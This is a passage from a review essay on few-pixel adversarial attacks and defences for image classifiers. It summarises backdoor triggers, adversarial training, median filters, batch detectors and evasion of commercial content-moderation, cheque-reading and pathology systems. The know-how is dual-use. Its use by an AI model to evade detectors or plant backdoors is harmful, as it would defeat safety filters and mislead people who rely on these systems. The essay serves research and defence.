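The label depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. Suppose the margin is the first of two final values minus the second. Raising both by 2 leaves the margin unchanged, while lowering the first by 2 and raising the second by 2 reduces it by 4. A propagation map shows the same strength in both cases. Spread through the layers explains how a change to one pixel can reach the final scores, which it must do to alter the label. It does not explain which of the changes that reach the scores cause errors.

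### Newer measurements

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how much a change grows from each layer to the next. They used two ResNets and two VGG networks on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. For each layer, they divided the squared size of the change by the number of values in the layer, then computed the ratio between successive layers. They used crops, flips and random noise to set an upper limit for ordinary growth between layers.

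Optimised changes exceeded at least one of these limits in 87.5% of cases, compared with 3.6% for ordinary changes. On average, the largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all ratios, so the growth was concentrated in one or a few steps.

These attacks could change every pixel slightly, so the figures may not hold for a one-pixel change, which is large from the start. Yun and colleagues compared attacks with ordinary changes, whereas Vargas and Su used their propagation maps to compare successful attacks with failed ones. An optimised change that narrowly fails may grow as much as one that succeeds.

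Comparable measurements of one-pixel changes in current networks seem to be lacking. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* found that nearly all the experiments used older convolutional designs and hardly any used transformers. It describes deeper residual networks as partly resilient and attributes this to skip connections and the way gradients flow through them. In the tests by Vargas and Su, the one-pixel attack succeeded less often on ResNet (33%) than on LeNet (59%), a much older and smaller network. But the two networks differ in too many ways for this to show that skip connections are the reason.

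### The same colour on a neighbouring pixel

Vargas and Su also tested how much the exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept the pixel change that worked for each vulnerable image. In separate tests, they applied the same change to a random pixel of the original image and to one of the eight pixels around the successful one.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a successful attack | 2,934 | 1,638 |
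| Success of the same change on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Success of the same change on a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The percentages cover only images on which the original attack had succeeded, not the whole test set. Changing a neighbouring pixel succeeded about seven times as often as changing a random one for LeNet, and about ten times as often for ResNet. The rates for random pixels suggest that, on average, about 50 of an image's 1,024 positions are vulnerable to the chosen change for LeNet and about 32 for ResNet. A few very vulnerable images could account for much of those averages.

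From these results, Vargas and Su infer that receptive fields are vulnerable, rather than single pixels or neurons. After five 3×3 layers, each pixel can influence 121 positions, and two adjacent pixels share 110 of them. Their effects can still differ, because a filter multiplies the two pixels by different weights. The smooth filters that Tomasini and colleagues found would make the effects more alike, but the first layer of their CIFAR-10 networks did not become smooth. This may help to explain why the same change fails on two thirds of neighbouring pixels.

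The full search of MNIST images in *AESOP*, which tested every pixel, found similar clusters, so the clustering is not just a by-product of the search method. However, some of it may come from the images themselves, since adjacent pixels usually show the same part of an object and have similar colours. Random pixels also land more often near the edges, where attacks rarely succeed. Repeating the test on a fully connected network would help show how much of the effect comes from convolution.

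*DeepDefense* (2025) reports that several differently trained models were about equally vulnerable to the one-pixel attack, and attributes this to networks of similar design sharing weaknesses at individual inputs. That explanation fits the similar rates for neighbouring pixels in LeNet and ResNet, but equal vulnerability could have other causes.

Vulnerable pixels can lie in the background as well as on the main object. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021), a one-pixel attack on a VGG-16 network succeeded on 43.4% of CIFAR-10 images when it could use any pixel, 41.6% when it could use only the foreground, and 18.2% when it could use only the background. If the three tests used the same images and missed few vulnerable ones, about 16% of the images were vulnerable in both areas. Roughly nine in ten images with a vulnerable background would then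 also have a vulnerable foreground, as one would expect if a narrow margin makes an image vulnerable at many positions.

An ordinary attack stops after finding one harmful pixel, so it reveals little about an image's vulnerable regions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, adapted differential evolution to find many harmful pixels in a single run by discouraging candidates from clustering around the same position. They used the method to map vulnerable regions in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and found that these differed between models.

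### A task with a known boundary

In photographs, it is hard to tell whether changing a pixel hid useful information or exposed a fault in the network. Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem with a much simpler task, based on finding the angle of a surgical instrument. Each black-and-white image contained a straight line through the centre, and the task was to determine whether the line's angle was between 0° and 40°.

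They made 15 sets of images, with sides of 16 to 80 pixels and angles in steps of 0.5°, 1° or 2°, and trained five small convolutional networks on each set. The training images included every line that could occur in the set, and all 75 networks classified them perfectly. They then flipped every pixel of every image, one at a time, which took about 70 million tests per network for the largest set.

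Every network made errors, but only when the line was close to 0° or 40°, the two boundaries between the classes. Errors were rarer in larger images. The pixel positions that caused errors formed regular patterns, mostly some distance from the edges of the line.

The positions matter because a flip on the edge of a line can make an image ambiguous. Suppose two images from different classes differ in exactly two pixels. Flipping either pixel in one image gives an image that is one flip away from both originals, so no classifier could be sure of the right label. Flipping a pixel elsewhere gives an image that is one flip from its original but three from the other, so the right label is still clear. Most of the errors that Kügler and colleagues found were on images whose label was still clear, so lost information does not explain them. The networks may have made these errors because the training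 images never contained a stray pixel away from the line, so the networks did not learn to ignore one.

The task also shows that a change can cause an error without spreading across the whole grid. These networks had only two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling. With 2×2 pooling, a flipped pixel in a 64×64 image can influence at most nine of roughly 256 positions in the last grid. The next, fully connected layer combines all the positions, so a change in a few of them can cause an error if the margin is narrow.

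### Attacked pixels and saliency maps

A saliency map ranks pixels by how strongly the probability of the true class responds to a tiny change in each one. For a colour pixel, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used the largest of the responses for red, green and blue. On ImageNet, their LocSearchAdv attack took over 23% of its pixels from the top tenth of this ranking. It was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to choose a pixel in the top tenth as one outside it, although most of the pixels it chose were outside.

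A closer match would be surprising, because the map describes tiny changes to the original image, while the attack makes larger changes over many rounds, each of which can alter the importance of the remaining pixels. Vargas and Su suggest that a successful one-pixel change may itself disrupt the saliency map, so that the pixels that normally determine the class lose some influence. They did not test this, but comparing the maps before and after successful and failed changes would be a simple way to do so.

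## How training and filtering alter sensitivity to a few pixels

Measurements on a trained network can show which pixels it depends on, but not why. To test causes, researchers train the same network design on different images, or against different attacks, and compare the results. Some of these networks rely almost entirely on a single pixel, while others withstand many more altered pixels than usual.

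### Teaching a network to rely on one pixel

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image. They used the same position and colour for all images of a class, so that pixel alone was enough to identify the class. They left the labels and the rest of each image unchanged. They wanted to protect photographs from unauthorised use by making them useless as training data.

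To choose the pixel for a class, a program compares all 8,192 combinations of a position and an extreme colour. For each one, it computes how far the pixel's colour would have to move in every image of the class, then scores the combination by

mean distance / variance of the distance.

A high score means the new colour is far from the original in nearly every image. For example, white scores well at the top-left pixel if that pixel is dark in almost all images of one class. The search takes about 30 seconds and doesn't use a network.

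The networks trained on these images did badly on unaltered test photographs:

| Network | Images | Accuracy after normal training | Accuracy after training with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 70.3% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 11.5% |
| CVT-7-4 (a small transformer) | CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 18.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 100 classes | 76.2% | 9.7% |

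Blind guessing would be right only 1% of the time on the ImageNet subset, so the ImageNet network did learn something from the photographs. Larger networks were not clearly better protected. Six versions of one design, with 0.37 million to 146 million weights, all scored between 14% and 22%.

Low accuracy shows that a network learned little from the photographs, but it doesn't show that the network relied on the pixel instead. Wu and colleagues tested this by applying to each training photograph the pixel change from another one, then checking whether the network predicted the label of the photograph the change came from. The ResNet-18 trained with the shortcut did so 72.4% of the time, compared with 9.8% for a normally trained one. The 72.4% figure may be too low because the test, as the paper defines it, transfers the difference between the old and new colours, so the pixel can miss its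 intended colour in the second photograph.

The same pixel changes lowered the normally trained network's accuracy on the training photographs only from 99.96% to 99.52%. The two networks had the same design, so the difference must come from training. Convolution and pooling do not stop one pixel from determining the label. An ordinary network probably ignores most pixel changes because single pixels in ordinary training images carry so little information about the class.

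A consistent position mattered more than a consistent colour. Accuracy on clean photographs was 46.2% when the position was fixed for each class and the colour varied at random. It was 85.3% when only the colour was fixed, perhaps because many photographs already contain that colour somewhere. When one position and colour per class were chosen at random rather than by a search, accuracy averaged 50.7% over ten runs.

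A backdoor attack exploits the same weakness but is harder to notice. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images and gives those images a label of the attacker's choice. The network learns the task normally from the remaining images, so it performs as expected on clean test data, but the trigger changes its answer. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) used a single bright pixel near the corner of MNIST digits as one of its triggers, and it worked almost every time. If such a pixel needed one exact colour, a random search would be unlikely to find it, but an exhaustive search like the one *AESOP* carried out on MNIST would find it.

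### Which training methods remove the shortcut

If a network relies on the pixel because doing so helps during training, making the pixel less dependable should weaken the effect. Wu and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Mixup blends pairs of training images, Cutout blanks out a random square, and RandAugment applies random distortions. The last four rows are for networks trained adversarially.

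| Training method | Trained on original images | Trained on images with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| Mixup | 94.8% | 33.1% |
| Cutout | 94.8% | 61.7% |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 82.7% | 11.1% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 0.5 | 87.7% | 43.3% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 1 | 82.6% | 50.3% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 2 | 73.5% | 73.7% |

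Cutout sometimes hides the informative pixel, so the network must also learn from the rest of the image. Adversarial training with faint changes does not give this protection. With a limit of 8/255, the attack can disturb the whole image but can barely alter a pixel that is already pure white or pure red, so that pixel may become the most reliable clue left.

The L2 results fit this explanation closely. A limit of 2 is more than the largest possible change to one colour pixel, so the attack can erase the pixel or replace it with another class's pixel. At that limit the shortcut had no effect, though the network was only about 74% accurate. Training seems to have to include large changes to one pixel to make a network ignore them.

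### Random noise during training

Noisy training pictures include large changes to single pixels, and training on them works well against noise of the same kind. In the experiment by Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, it restored nearly all the accuracy that ResNet-18 had lost to noise. The lower error on ImageNet-C after fine-tuning with noise suggests that some of the benefit carries over to other corruptions, but an average over many corruptions does not show which ones.

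There is less reason to expect training on random pixel changes to protect against a search for harmful ones. Suppose that only one in a million random one-pixel changes to an image causes an error. If training shows the network that image 100 times, with a new random pixel change each time, the chance that it includes a harmful one is about 1 in 10,000. With 200 altered pixels each time, the chance of including at least one of the harmful pixel changes is about 2%. The network may generalise from the harmless changes it sees, so the training might still give some protection.

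Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, compared eight adversarial training methods with and without added random noise, measuring robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20 altered pixels. Noise improved robust accuracy with every method, by 0.3 to 15.9 percentage points. The smallest gain, from 0.0% to 0.3%, came with the simplest method. Every network also trained on attacked images, so the comparison does not measure the effect of noise alone.

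### Training against few-pixel attacks

Adversarial training runs an attack at every step. The attack alters a batch of images using the network's current weights, and the training program then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. Zhong and Liu did this with 20 steps of sparse-PGD and called the method sAT. Their second method, sTRADES, learns the correct labels from the original images and penalises any difference that the attack makes to the output:

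training loss = loss on the original image + β × difference between the two outputs.

A larger β puts more weight on stability. During training, both methods let the attack alter 120 pixels of each CIFAR-10 image, compared with 20 in the main tests.

This training lowered accuracy on the original test images from 93.9% for an undefended ResNet-18 to 84.5% for the sAT network and 89.8% for the sTRADES network. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares these two networks with nine existing networks trained against L-infinity or L2 attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 altered pixels, as a range where there are several networks.

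| Training | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (5 networks) | 8.7–10.0% | 5.8–16.3% | 5.2–8.9% | 3.1–8.5% |
| L2 (4 networks) | 6.3–15.4% | 10.9–18.2% | 4.7–13.7% | 6.4–11.8% |
| sAT | 75.4% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| sTRADES | 84.0% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |

In these figures, training against faint changes achieves very little, but it achieves more with smaller pixel budgets. The next table gives robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack for a standard network, one of the L-infinity networks, one of the L2 networks and the sAT network.

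| Altered pixels | Standard | L-infinity | L2 | sAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 44.3% | 59.7% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23.6% | 31.3% | 59.2% |
| 20 | not tested | 6.3% | 4.7% | 35.2% |
| 30 | not tested | 0.7% | 0.0% | 19.5% |

With five altered pixels, these two networks do far better than the standard one, so on CIFAR-10, resistance to faint changes carries over to large changes in a few pixels. On ImageNet, the three convolutional networks with L-infinity training gained at most a few percentage points. The two sets of experiments differ in image size, number of classes and pixel budget, any of which might explain the smaller gain on ImageNet.

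Zhong and Liu also tested two networks trained against L1 attacks, which tend to concentrate their changes in fewer values. Both networks kept about 17% robust accuracy with 20 altered pixels, more than any of the L-infinity or L2 networks tested, but their accuracy on unaltered images was only 76% to 81%.

Training against a weak attack can leave a network with little protection against a stronger one. Two other networks were trained on few-pixel changes made by PGD₀, the simpler gradient attack from the earlier comparison. They kept 56% and 61% robust accuracy against PGD₀, but only 2.4% and 4.5% against sparse-AutoAttack. Almost all the networks trained on faint changes scored higher against sparse-AutoAttack, even though PGD₀, like sparse-AutoAttack, changes only a few pixels.

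### Why gradient attacks overstate the protection

Testing the sAT and sTRADES networks only with projected sparse-PGD gives robust accuracies of 75.4% and 84.0%, but Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, reduces them to 35.2% and 61.4%. Older gradient attacks are no better than sparse-PGD here, with σ-zero leaving accuracies of 78.4% and 85.8%.

The sAT and sTRADES networks were both trained on images that sparse-PGD had altered. Such training can reduce the loss on these images by making harmful changes rarer, but also by making the gradient point away from them. Measurements during a search suggest that the gradient also became misleading in this way. Late in the search, the rank correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was −0.24 for sAT and −0.17 for sTRADES, so pixels predicted to be harmful tended to be less harmful than average. Choosing colours by the gradient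 found the most harmful of eight extreme colours in 13% of cases for sAT and 11% for sTRADES, about as often as chance.

A misleading gradient can repeatedly lead sparse-PGD to worse pixels, but not GRS, because GRS checks each step. On sTRADES, GRS even beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 percentage points, despite using the gradient. The measurements of single steps do not explain this result.

### Patches give a lower ceiling

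Another experiment by Zhong and Liu implies that the figures from sparse-AutoAttack and GRS are still too high for sTRADES. They attacked the network with small square patches in which every pixel could take any valid colour. Two 3×3 patches alter at most 18 pixels, so a perfect attack with 20 freely placed pixels would do at least as much damage as any attack with these patches.

The patch version of sparse-AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 46.7%, while the version with 20 free pixels reduced it only to 61.7%. Ordinary accuracy is 89.8% in both tests, which indicates that they used the same network. If so, the network's true robust accuracy against 20 altered pixels is at most about 47%.

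The gap is much wider on larger images. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, a network trained with sAT kept 61.2% robust accuracy against 200 freely placed pixels, but 10.0% against two 10×10 patches, which also cover at most 200 pixels.

Zhong and Liu reasonably interpret the patch results as a failure to resist an unfamiliar kind of change. However, the free-pixel attacks were also allowed to make every one of these changes and failed to find them. Patches are probably easier to find because there are far fewer possible patches than combinations of free pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has only about 405,000 pairs of positions for two 3×3 patches. Neighbouring pixels also pass through the same filters, so their effects may reinforce one another.

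Training on few-pixel changes protected networks against the attacks tested. A standard network had only 1.7% robust accuracy against two 3×3 patches, and training on such patches raised this to 72.3%. But it is uncertain how much few-pixel training helps against all possible 20-pixel changes, and sAT's advantage on ImageNet might be quite small.

### Why this training is unstable

Training against few-pixel attacks is harder than training against faint changes, because the most harmful pixels can change completely after a tiny adjustment to the weights. Zhong and colleagues express this as a bound. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two settings of the weights, g₁ and g₂ the gradients of the training loss at those settings, and δ₁ and δ₂ the most harmful changes to an image. If the network's outputs vary smoothly enough, then

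|g₁ − g₂| ≤ A |θ₁ − θ₂| + L |δ₁ − δ₂| + c,

where A, L and c are constants that depend on the network. As the two settings approach each other, the first term shrinks to zero, but the second need not. The training program may then find that the direction it has just followed is no longer useful.

The perturbation can jump much further when the attack is limited to a few pixels than when it has an L-infinity or L2 limit. If the attack switches from one set of 120 colour pixels to a completely different set, and changes every channel value by 1, the L2 distance between the two perturbations is √720, or about 27. That distance can be at most about 3.5 on CIFAR-10 under the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, and at most 1 under an L2 limit of 0.5.

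To save time, Zhong and colleagues trained with one attack step instead of 20, but the basic version of sAT then failed. One network had a robust accuracy of 0.0% under sparse-AutoAttack, even though it correctly labelled 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack and only 77.5% of unaltered images. Weakening the same pixel changes did not expose the problem, so the researchers concluded that the one-step attack chose poor positions rather than poor colours.

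It is odd for a network to classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. The attack uses the correct label to choose its changes, so the network may have learned to use those changes as a clue to the label, as with the one-pixel shortcut. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Two changes largely solved the problem: replacing all-or-nothing labels with "soft" labels that give some probability to other classes, and including the loss on clean images. Combined with random noise, they gave 63.0% robust accuracy after 50 minutes of training, compared with 61.7% for the original 20-step sTRADES after five and a half hours. The 20-step version of the improved method reached 65.5%. Both versions lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.8% to about 82%. These robust accuracies were measured using attacks with free pixels, so patches might lower them too.

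### What a median filter removes

A defender can also filter the input instead of changing the network. A 3×3 median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of the nine values in the square centred on it. Suppose those values are 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, 105 and 106, with 102 in the centre. If someone changes the centre to 255, the median rises from 102 to 103, so a change of 153 in the input becomes a change of 1 in the output. A 3×3 averaging filter would leave a change of 17 at each of nine positions.

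One altered value, however extreme, can only shift the median to a neighbouring value in the sorted list. A median filter therefore works well against isolated faults such as hot pixels, and should stop most one-pixel attacks designed for the unfiltered network. *Feature Squeezing* also uses such a filter to detect attacks, by comparing the network's outputs before and after smoothing. But the filter removes real detail too. A line one pixel wide disappears because it fills only three of the nine pixels in each square.

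An attacker who knows about the filter can place the altered pixels together, since changing five of the nine values in a window is enough to control the median. If a 3×3 patch turns white, the filter restores the four corners, whose windows contain only four white pixels, but leaves the other five pixels white. In a solid white 4×5 block, 16 of the 20 pixels stay white. The attacker can also treat the filter and network as one classifier and run Sparse-RS on the pair, since that attack needs only the outputs.

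### A detector that judges batches

Another defence, described in *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), flags attacks instead of correcting the label. It compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean reference images. It measures how widely the numbers computed just before the classifier's final layer vary between images, and how much they change when faint random noise is added to each image. Attacked images often differ from clean ones in both respects.

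The detector combines the two measurements into one score. To set the threshold, it pools the incoming and reference images, then repeatedly splits them at random and recomputes the score. It raises an alarm if the original score exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones, so about one clean batch in 20 causes a false alarm.

On CIFAR-10, the detector USAD caught essentially every batch of 50 images altered by sparse-PGD, whether the attack changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels per image. But those batches contained only images from successful attacks. An attacker who needs only one wrong label can hide one altered image among many ordinary ones, and USAD does not identify which images in a batch are suspicious.

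In tests with faint changes to all pixels, USAD detected 90% of batches in which 20 of the 50 images were attacked, but only 35% of batches in which 10 were. It might do better or worse when only some images in a batch have few-pixel changes, but the paper gives no results for that case.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the detector and uses faint changes to cause errors while lowering the detector's score. The detection rate fell from 100% to 82% for batches of 10 images but stayed at 100% for batches of 30 or more. This is encouraging, but the study's iterative attacks took only five steps, compared with the 10,000 that Sparse-RS and GRS use. A few-pixel attacker could add the detector's score to the acceptance rule of either search and keep only pixel changes that lower the margin without raising the score.

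## Tests on deployed systems and medical images

In the previous experiments, researchers ran the networks on their own computers, where they could submit any image and see every score for free. A commercial service may charge for each query, return only some of its scores and process an image before classifying it. Researchers have still caused errors in such services, both by adding random noise and by searching for harmful pixel changes.

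### Random noise on Google's service

On 7 April 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran tested the demonstration website of Google's Cloud Vision, a service that labels pictures, finds faces and reads text (*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, 2017). They added impulse noise to each picture at a density of 5%, then raised the density in steps of 5 percentage points until no returned label matched an original one.

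For 100 ImageNet photographs, this took an average density of 14.25%, and 35% was enough for every photograph. For 40 pictures of faces, the service stopped detecting the face at an average density of 23.8%.

The density is the share of colour values that change, not the share of pixels. If the noise affects red, green and blue independently, a density of 14.25% alters 1 − 0.8575³, or about 37%, of the pixels. Even the starting density of 5% alters about 14% of them. The experiment therefore shows that heavy random noise can mislead the service, but it doesn't show what changing a few random pixels would do. The test for success was also strict, so the top label may have changed at a lower density while another correct label remained in the list.

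Hosseini and colleagues then restored the pictures with a filter that estimates damaged values from neighbouring pixels, and the service returned mostly the original labels. For example, 10% noise had changed the labels of a gazelle photograph to "Ecosystem", "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower". After filtering, the service again returned "Mammal" at 92% and "Gazelle" at 91%, the same scores as for the original, so the noisy picture still contained enough information to identify the animal.

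### Pixels inside and outside the subject

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested services from Baidu, Alibaba, Google, Amazon (AWS) and Microsoft (Azure) that flag violent images, pornographic images or pictures of politicians. They collected 100 images of each kind and shrank them to 224×224 pixels. For each service, they kept only the images it flagged correctly.

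Li and colleagues' Single-Pixel attack recoloured more and more pixels within the subject of each image, up to 2,000 pixels, or 4% of the image. A separate network marked the subject, which was a person or, for politicians, a face. The method falls between random and optimised changes because the researchers used this network to choose the region but did not use the service's scores to choose individual pixels.

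Their local search did use the scores. In each round it tested 50 random pixels in the subject, one at a time, and kept the ten changes that lowered the score most. It ran for at most 30 rounds, so it could alter about 300 pixels.

| Service | Kind of image | Images | Success, recolouring the subject | Success, local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | violence | 32 | 88% | 100% |
| Baidu | politicians | 45 | 96% | 60% |
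| Baidu | pornography | 95 | 13% | 34% |
| Alibaba | violence | 67 | 49% | 72% |
| Alibaba | politicians | 49 | 86% | 46% |
| Alibaba | pornography | 67 | 12% | 19% |
| Google | violence | 30 | 8% | not tested |
| Google | pornography | 90 | 59% | not tested |
| AWS | politicians | 57 | 84% | not tested |
| AWS | pornography | 84 | 50% | not tested |
| Azure | pornography | 54 | 91% | 54% |

The 8% for violence on Google is doubtful, because a figure caption in the same paper gives 0%.

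On Baidu's violence detector, the local search succeeded on every image, altering 38 pixels on average (0.08%) and using about 200 queries. Recolouring the subject without feedback succeeded less often than the local search on this detector, but more often for politicians. The two methods had different pixel budgets, so their success rates don't show how much the feedback helped.

Recolouring pixels within the subject of pornographic images caused many more errors than recolouring the same number anywhere in the image. In a preliminary test with 100 animal photographs, painting the whole background black or white also caused errors, on about 40% of the photographs with Baidu's animal classifier and on 38% to 80% with three networks the researchers ran themselves.

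Some of the errors may come from lost information. If a politician's face fills 50×50 pixels, 500 altered pixels cover a fifth of it. Li and colleagues judged that people could still recognise the faces, but that doesn't show that the detectors had as much usable information as before.

A median filter, applied before the images reached the services, reduced the success of recolouring to less than 5% for pornographic images and roughly halved it for the other two kinds. It also stopped the local search from working, because it removed the small changes that the search needed to compare. Heavy salt-and-pepper noise was harder to remove. It fooled every detector on every image when no filter was used, and still succeeded on 61% to 100% of images on Google, Azure and Baidu after median filtering.

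### Optimised few-pixel attacks on Google's service

A later test changed a much smaller share of the pixels than the noise experiment. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) describes a black-box search that first creates a random picture in which every colour value is at one of its two extremes. The search then varies only which pixels it copies from that picture into the original. It records which replacements made the result worse, tends to keep influential pixels, and favours new pixels whose colour differs most from the original. Like Sparse-RS, it accepts a new set of pixels only if the loss falls.

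Vo and colleagues tested the attack on Google Cloud Vision with ten images, allowing 250 altered pixels (0.5%) and 5,000 queries per image. It produced the chosen wrong label for all ten, after 99 to 3,800 queries. Sparse-RS failed on four of the images according to the paper's main text, or five according to its detailed results. At the price Li and colleagues list for Google in 2019, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the longest successful search would have cost less than $6.

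Some of these successes are not clear errors. The attack changed the top label of a yellow lady's slipper orchid to "flowering plant", which is also correct. It also changed "car" to "window", which may be correct because most cars have windows. A service with thousands of overlapping labels can return a different label that is still correct. Hosseini and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring every label to be unrelated to the original ones.

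Attacks that may change every pixel slightly can need far fewer queries than few-pixel attacks. The attack in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) prepares its changes on 20 other networks, then tests them on Google's service. An older attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses only queries and tries to remove the top three labels.

| Study | Service | Images | Change | Queries per image | Success rate |
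|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Google, 2017 | 100 | random, about 37% of pixels on average | up to 7 noise levels | 100% |
| Li and colleagues | Baidu violence detector | 32 | optimised, 0.08% of pixels on average | about 200 | 100% |
| *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* | Google | 50 | optimised, no limit on the number of pixels | up to 5,000 | 70% |
| *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* | Google | 100 | optimised, every value by at most 12 of 255 | 2.9 on average | 91% |
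| Vo and colleagues | Google | 10 | optimised, 0.5% of pixels | 99 to 3,800 | 100% |

The random noise altered about 74 times the share of pixels that BruSLeAttack did. This is consistent with the contrast found in the laboratory but doesn't measure it, because the studies used different images and different definitions of success, and Google may have changed its models between them. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) notes that the service had become more robust to altered inputs over the preceding years. A fair comparison would test random and optimised changes of 250 pixels on the same service on the same day.

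A service can also make the search harder by adding randomness to its answers. In a laboratory test by Vo and colleagues, BruSLeAttack with 100 pixels and 5,000 queries reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet to 1.0%. With a defence that adds random noise, accuracy was still 42.6%. Harmful changes may still exist in such a system, but the search gets less reliable feedback.

### Newer services

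Tests from 2025 cover more recent commercial models but use other kinds of change. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Its attack limits how much each pixel value can change but can alter any number of pixels. *MMDT* (2025) tested models with Gaussian noise, which alters nearly every pixel. GPT-4o averaged 60.6% on the noisy images, apparently the same as on clean ones, while the older GPT-4V averaged 43.1% on noisy images and 50.0% on clean ones.

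Neither result shows how these models respond to a few strongly altered pixels. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a study of defences, still treats BruSLeAttack as the strongest black-box few-pixel attack, but tests it on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* found almost no standardised one-pixel results for the image-processing parts of models that handle both images and text. Results from the older services are therefore a poor guide to how current ones behave.

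### One pixel in a pathology image

Pathologists look for mitoses, or dividing cells, to judge how fast a tumour is growing. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked an open-source IBM network that detects mitoses in breast-cancer slides. They divided the slides into 64×64-pixel patches, so one pixel was 0.024% of a patch. They used only patches on which the network was confident and correct, with a mitosis score above 0.9 or below 0.1. They then used differential evolution to search for a one-pixel change that would move the score past 0.5.

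| Direction | Patches | Searches that continued past the first generation | Successes | Share of continued searches | Share of all patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitosis to normal | 5,343 | 3,749 | 3,407 | 91% | 64% |
| Normal to mitosis | 80,725 | 205 | 173 | 84% | 0.2% |

The paper reports success rates of 91% and 84%, and the 2026 review repeats the 91%. Both rates exclude searches that stopped after the first generation because the 200 initial candidates all gave nearly the same score. Those searches hardly changed the score and count as failures, so 64% and 0.2% are better estimates of how often the attack works. These two figures are still only lower limits on the share of patches that are vulnerable.

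Korpihalkola and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to recognise a mitosis as a large dark blob. This would explain why hiding a mitosis was so much easier than faking one, since one bright pixel can disrupt a blob but can't create one. The most common colour in the successful attacks was pure yellow, which stands out against the dark area in the paper's example.

The experiment had no separate random baseline, but one search gives some idea of how much optimisation helped. The best of its 200 initial candidates lowered the score to almost 0.5, and a few more generations lowered it below 0.1.

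A wrong label for one patch is not a wrong diagnosis, because a slide contains many patches. An attacker who wanted to lower the slide's mitosis count would probably have to alter a pixel in many of them. The researchers queried a copy of the network in a software container, not a system in use at a hospital.

The review also lists a medical test in which a one-pixel attack lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 88% to 69%. In another, the attack worked less well on greyscale images than on colour ones, perhaps because it can't give a grey pixel an unusual hue.

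### Reading printed words and cheques

Systems that read text often convert a picture to pure black and white first, so an attacker can only flip pixels from one to the other. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) presents SCAR, a search that repeatedly flips the pixel that most lowers the system's confidence in the correct answer. To make the changes less visible, SCAR normally considers only pixels on the border between black and white areas. It saves queries by first testing the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixels that had a large effect in the previous round.

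One test used 100 images of four-letter English words that Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for reading printed text, had read correctly. For about half of the images, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract read a different English word. Nonsense readings, such as "oe" for "one", did not count as successes.

Random flips were much less effective. When the researchers flipped each pixel of the word "idle" in turn, most flips made Tesseract more confident in the correct word. SCAR needed five well-chosen flips to change that word. Tesseract uses a recurrent network, which processes its input as a sequence, so the contrast between random and chosen pixels also appears outside ordinary convolutional classifiers.

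Balkanski and colleagues also licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply most major US banks. This software was harder to attack because one classifier reads the amount in digits, another reads it in words, and the cheque is flagged if they disagree. The attack first lowers both classifiers' confidence in the true amount. It then picks the wrong amount that both now rate as most likely, and searches for further pixel flips that make each classifier read that amount.

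The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In one example, the software read a cheque for $401 as $701. In about three quarters of the successes, both classifiers gave the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%. These cases needed about 12 flipped pixels in the digits and 15 in the words on average, on images 1,000 pixels wide. They also needed more than 10,000 queries per cheque, so a limit on repeated submissions would seriously hinder the attack.

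### From a camera to a digital pixel

Nearly all of these attacks altered a digital file. A mark on a real object would have to survive several steps before it became the intended pixel:

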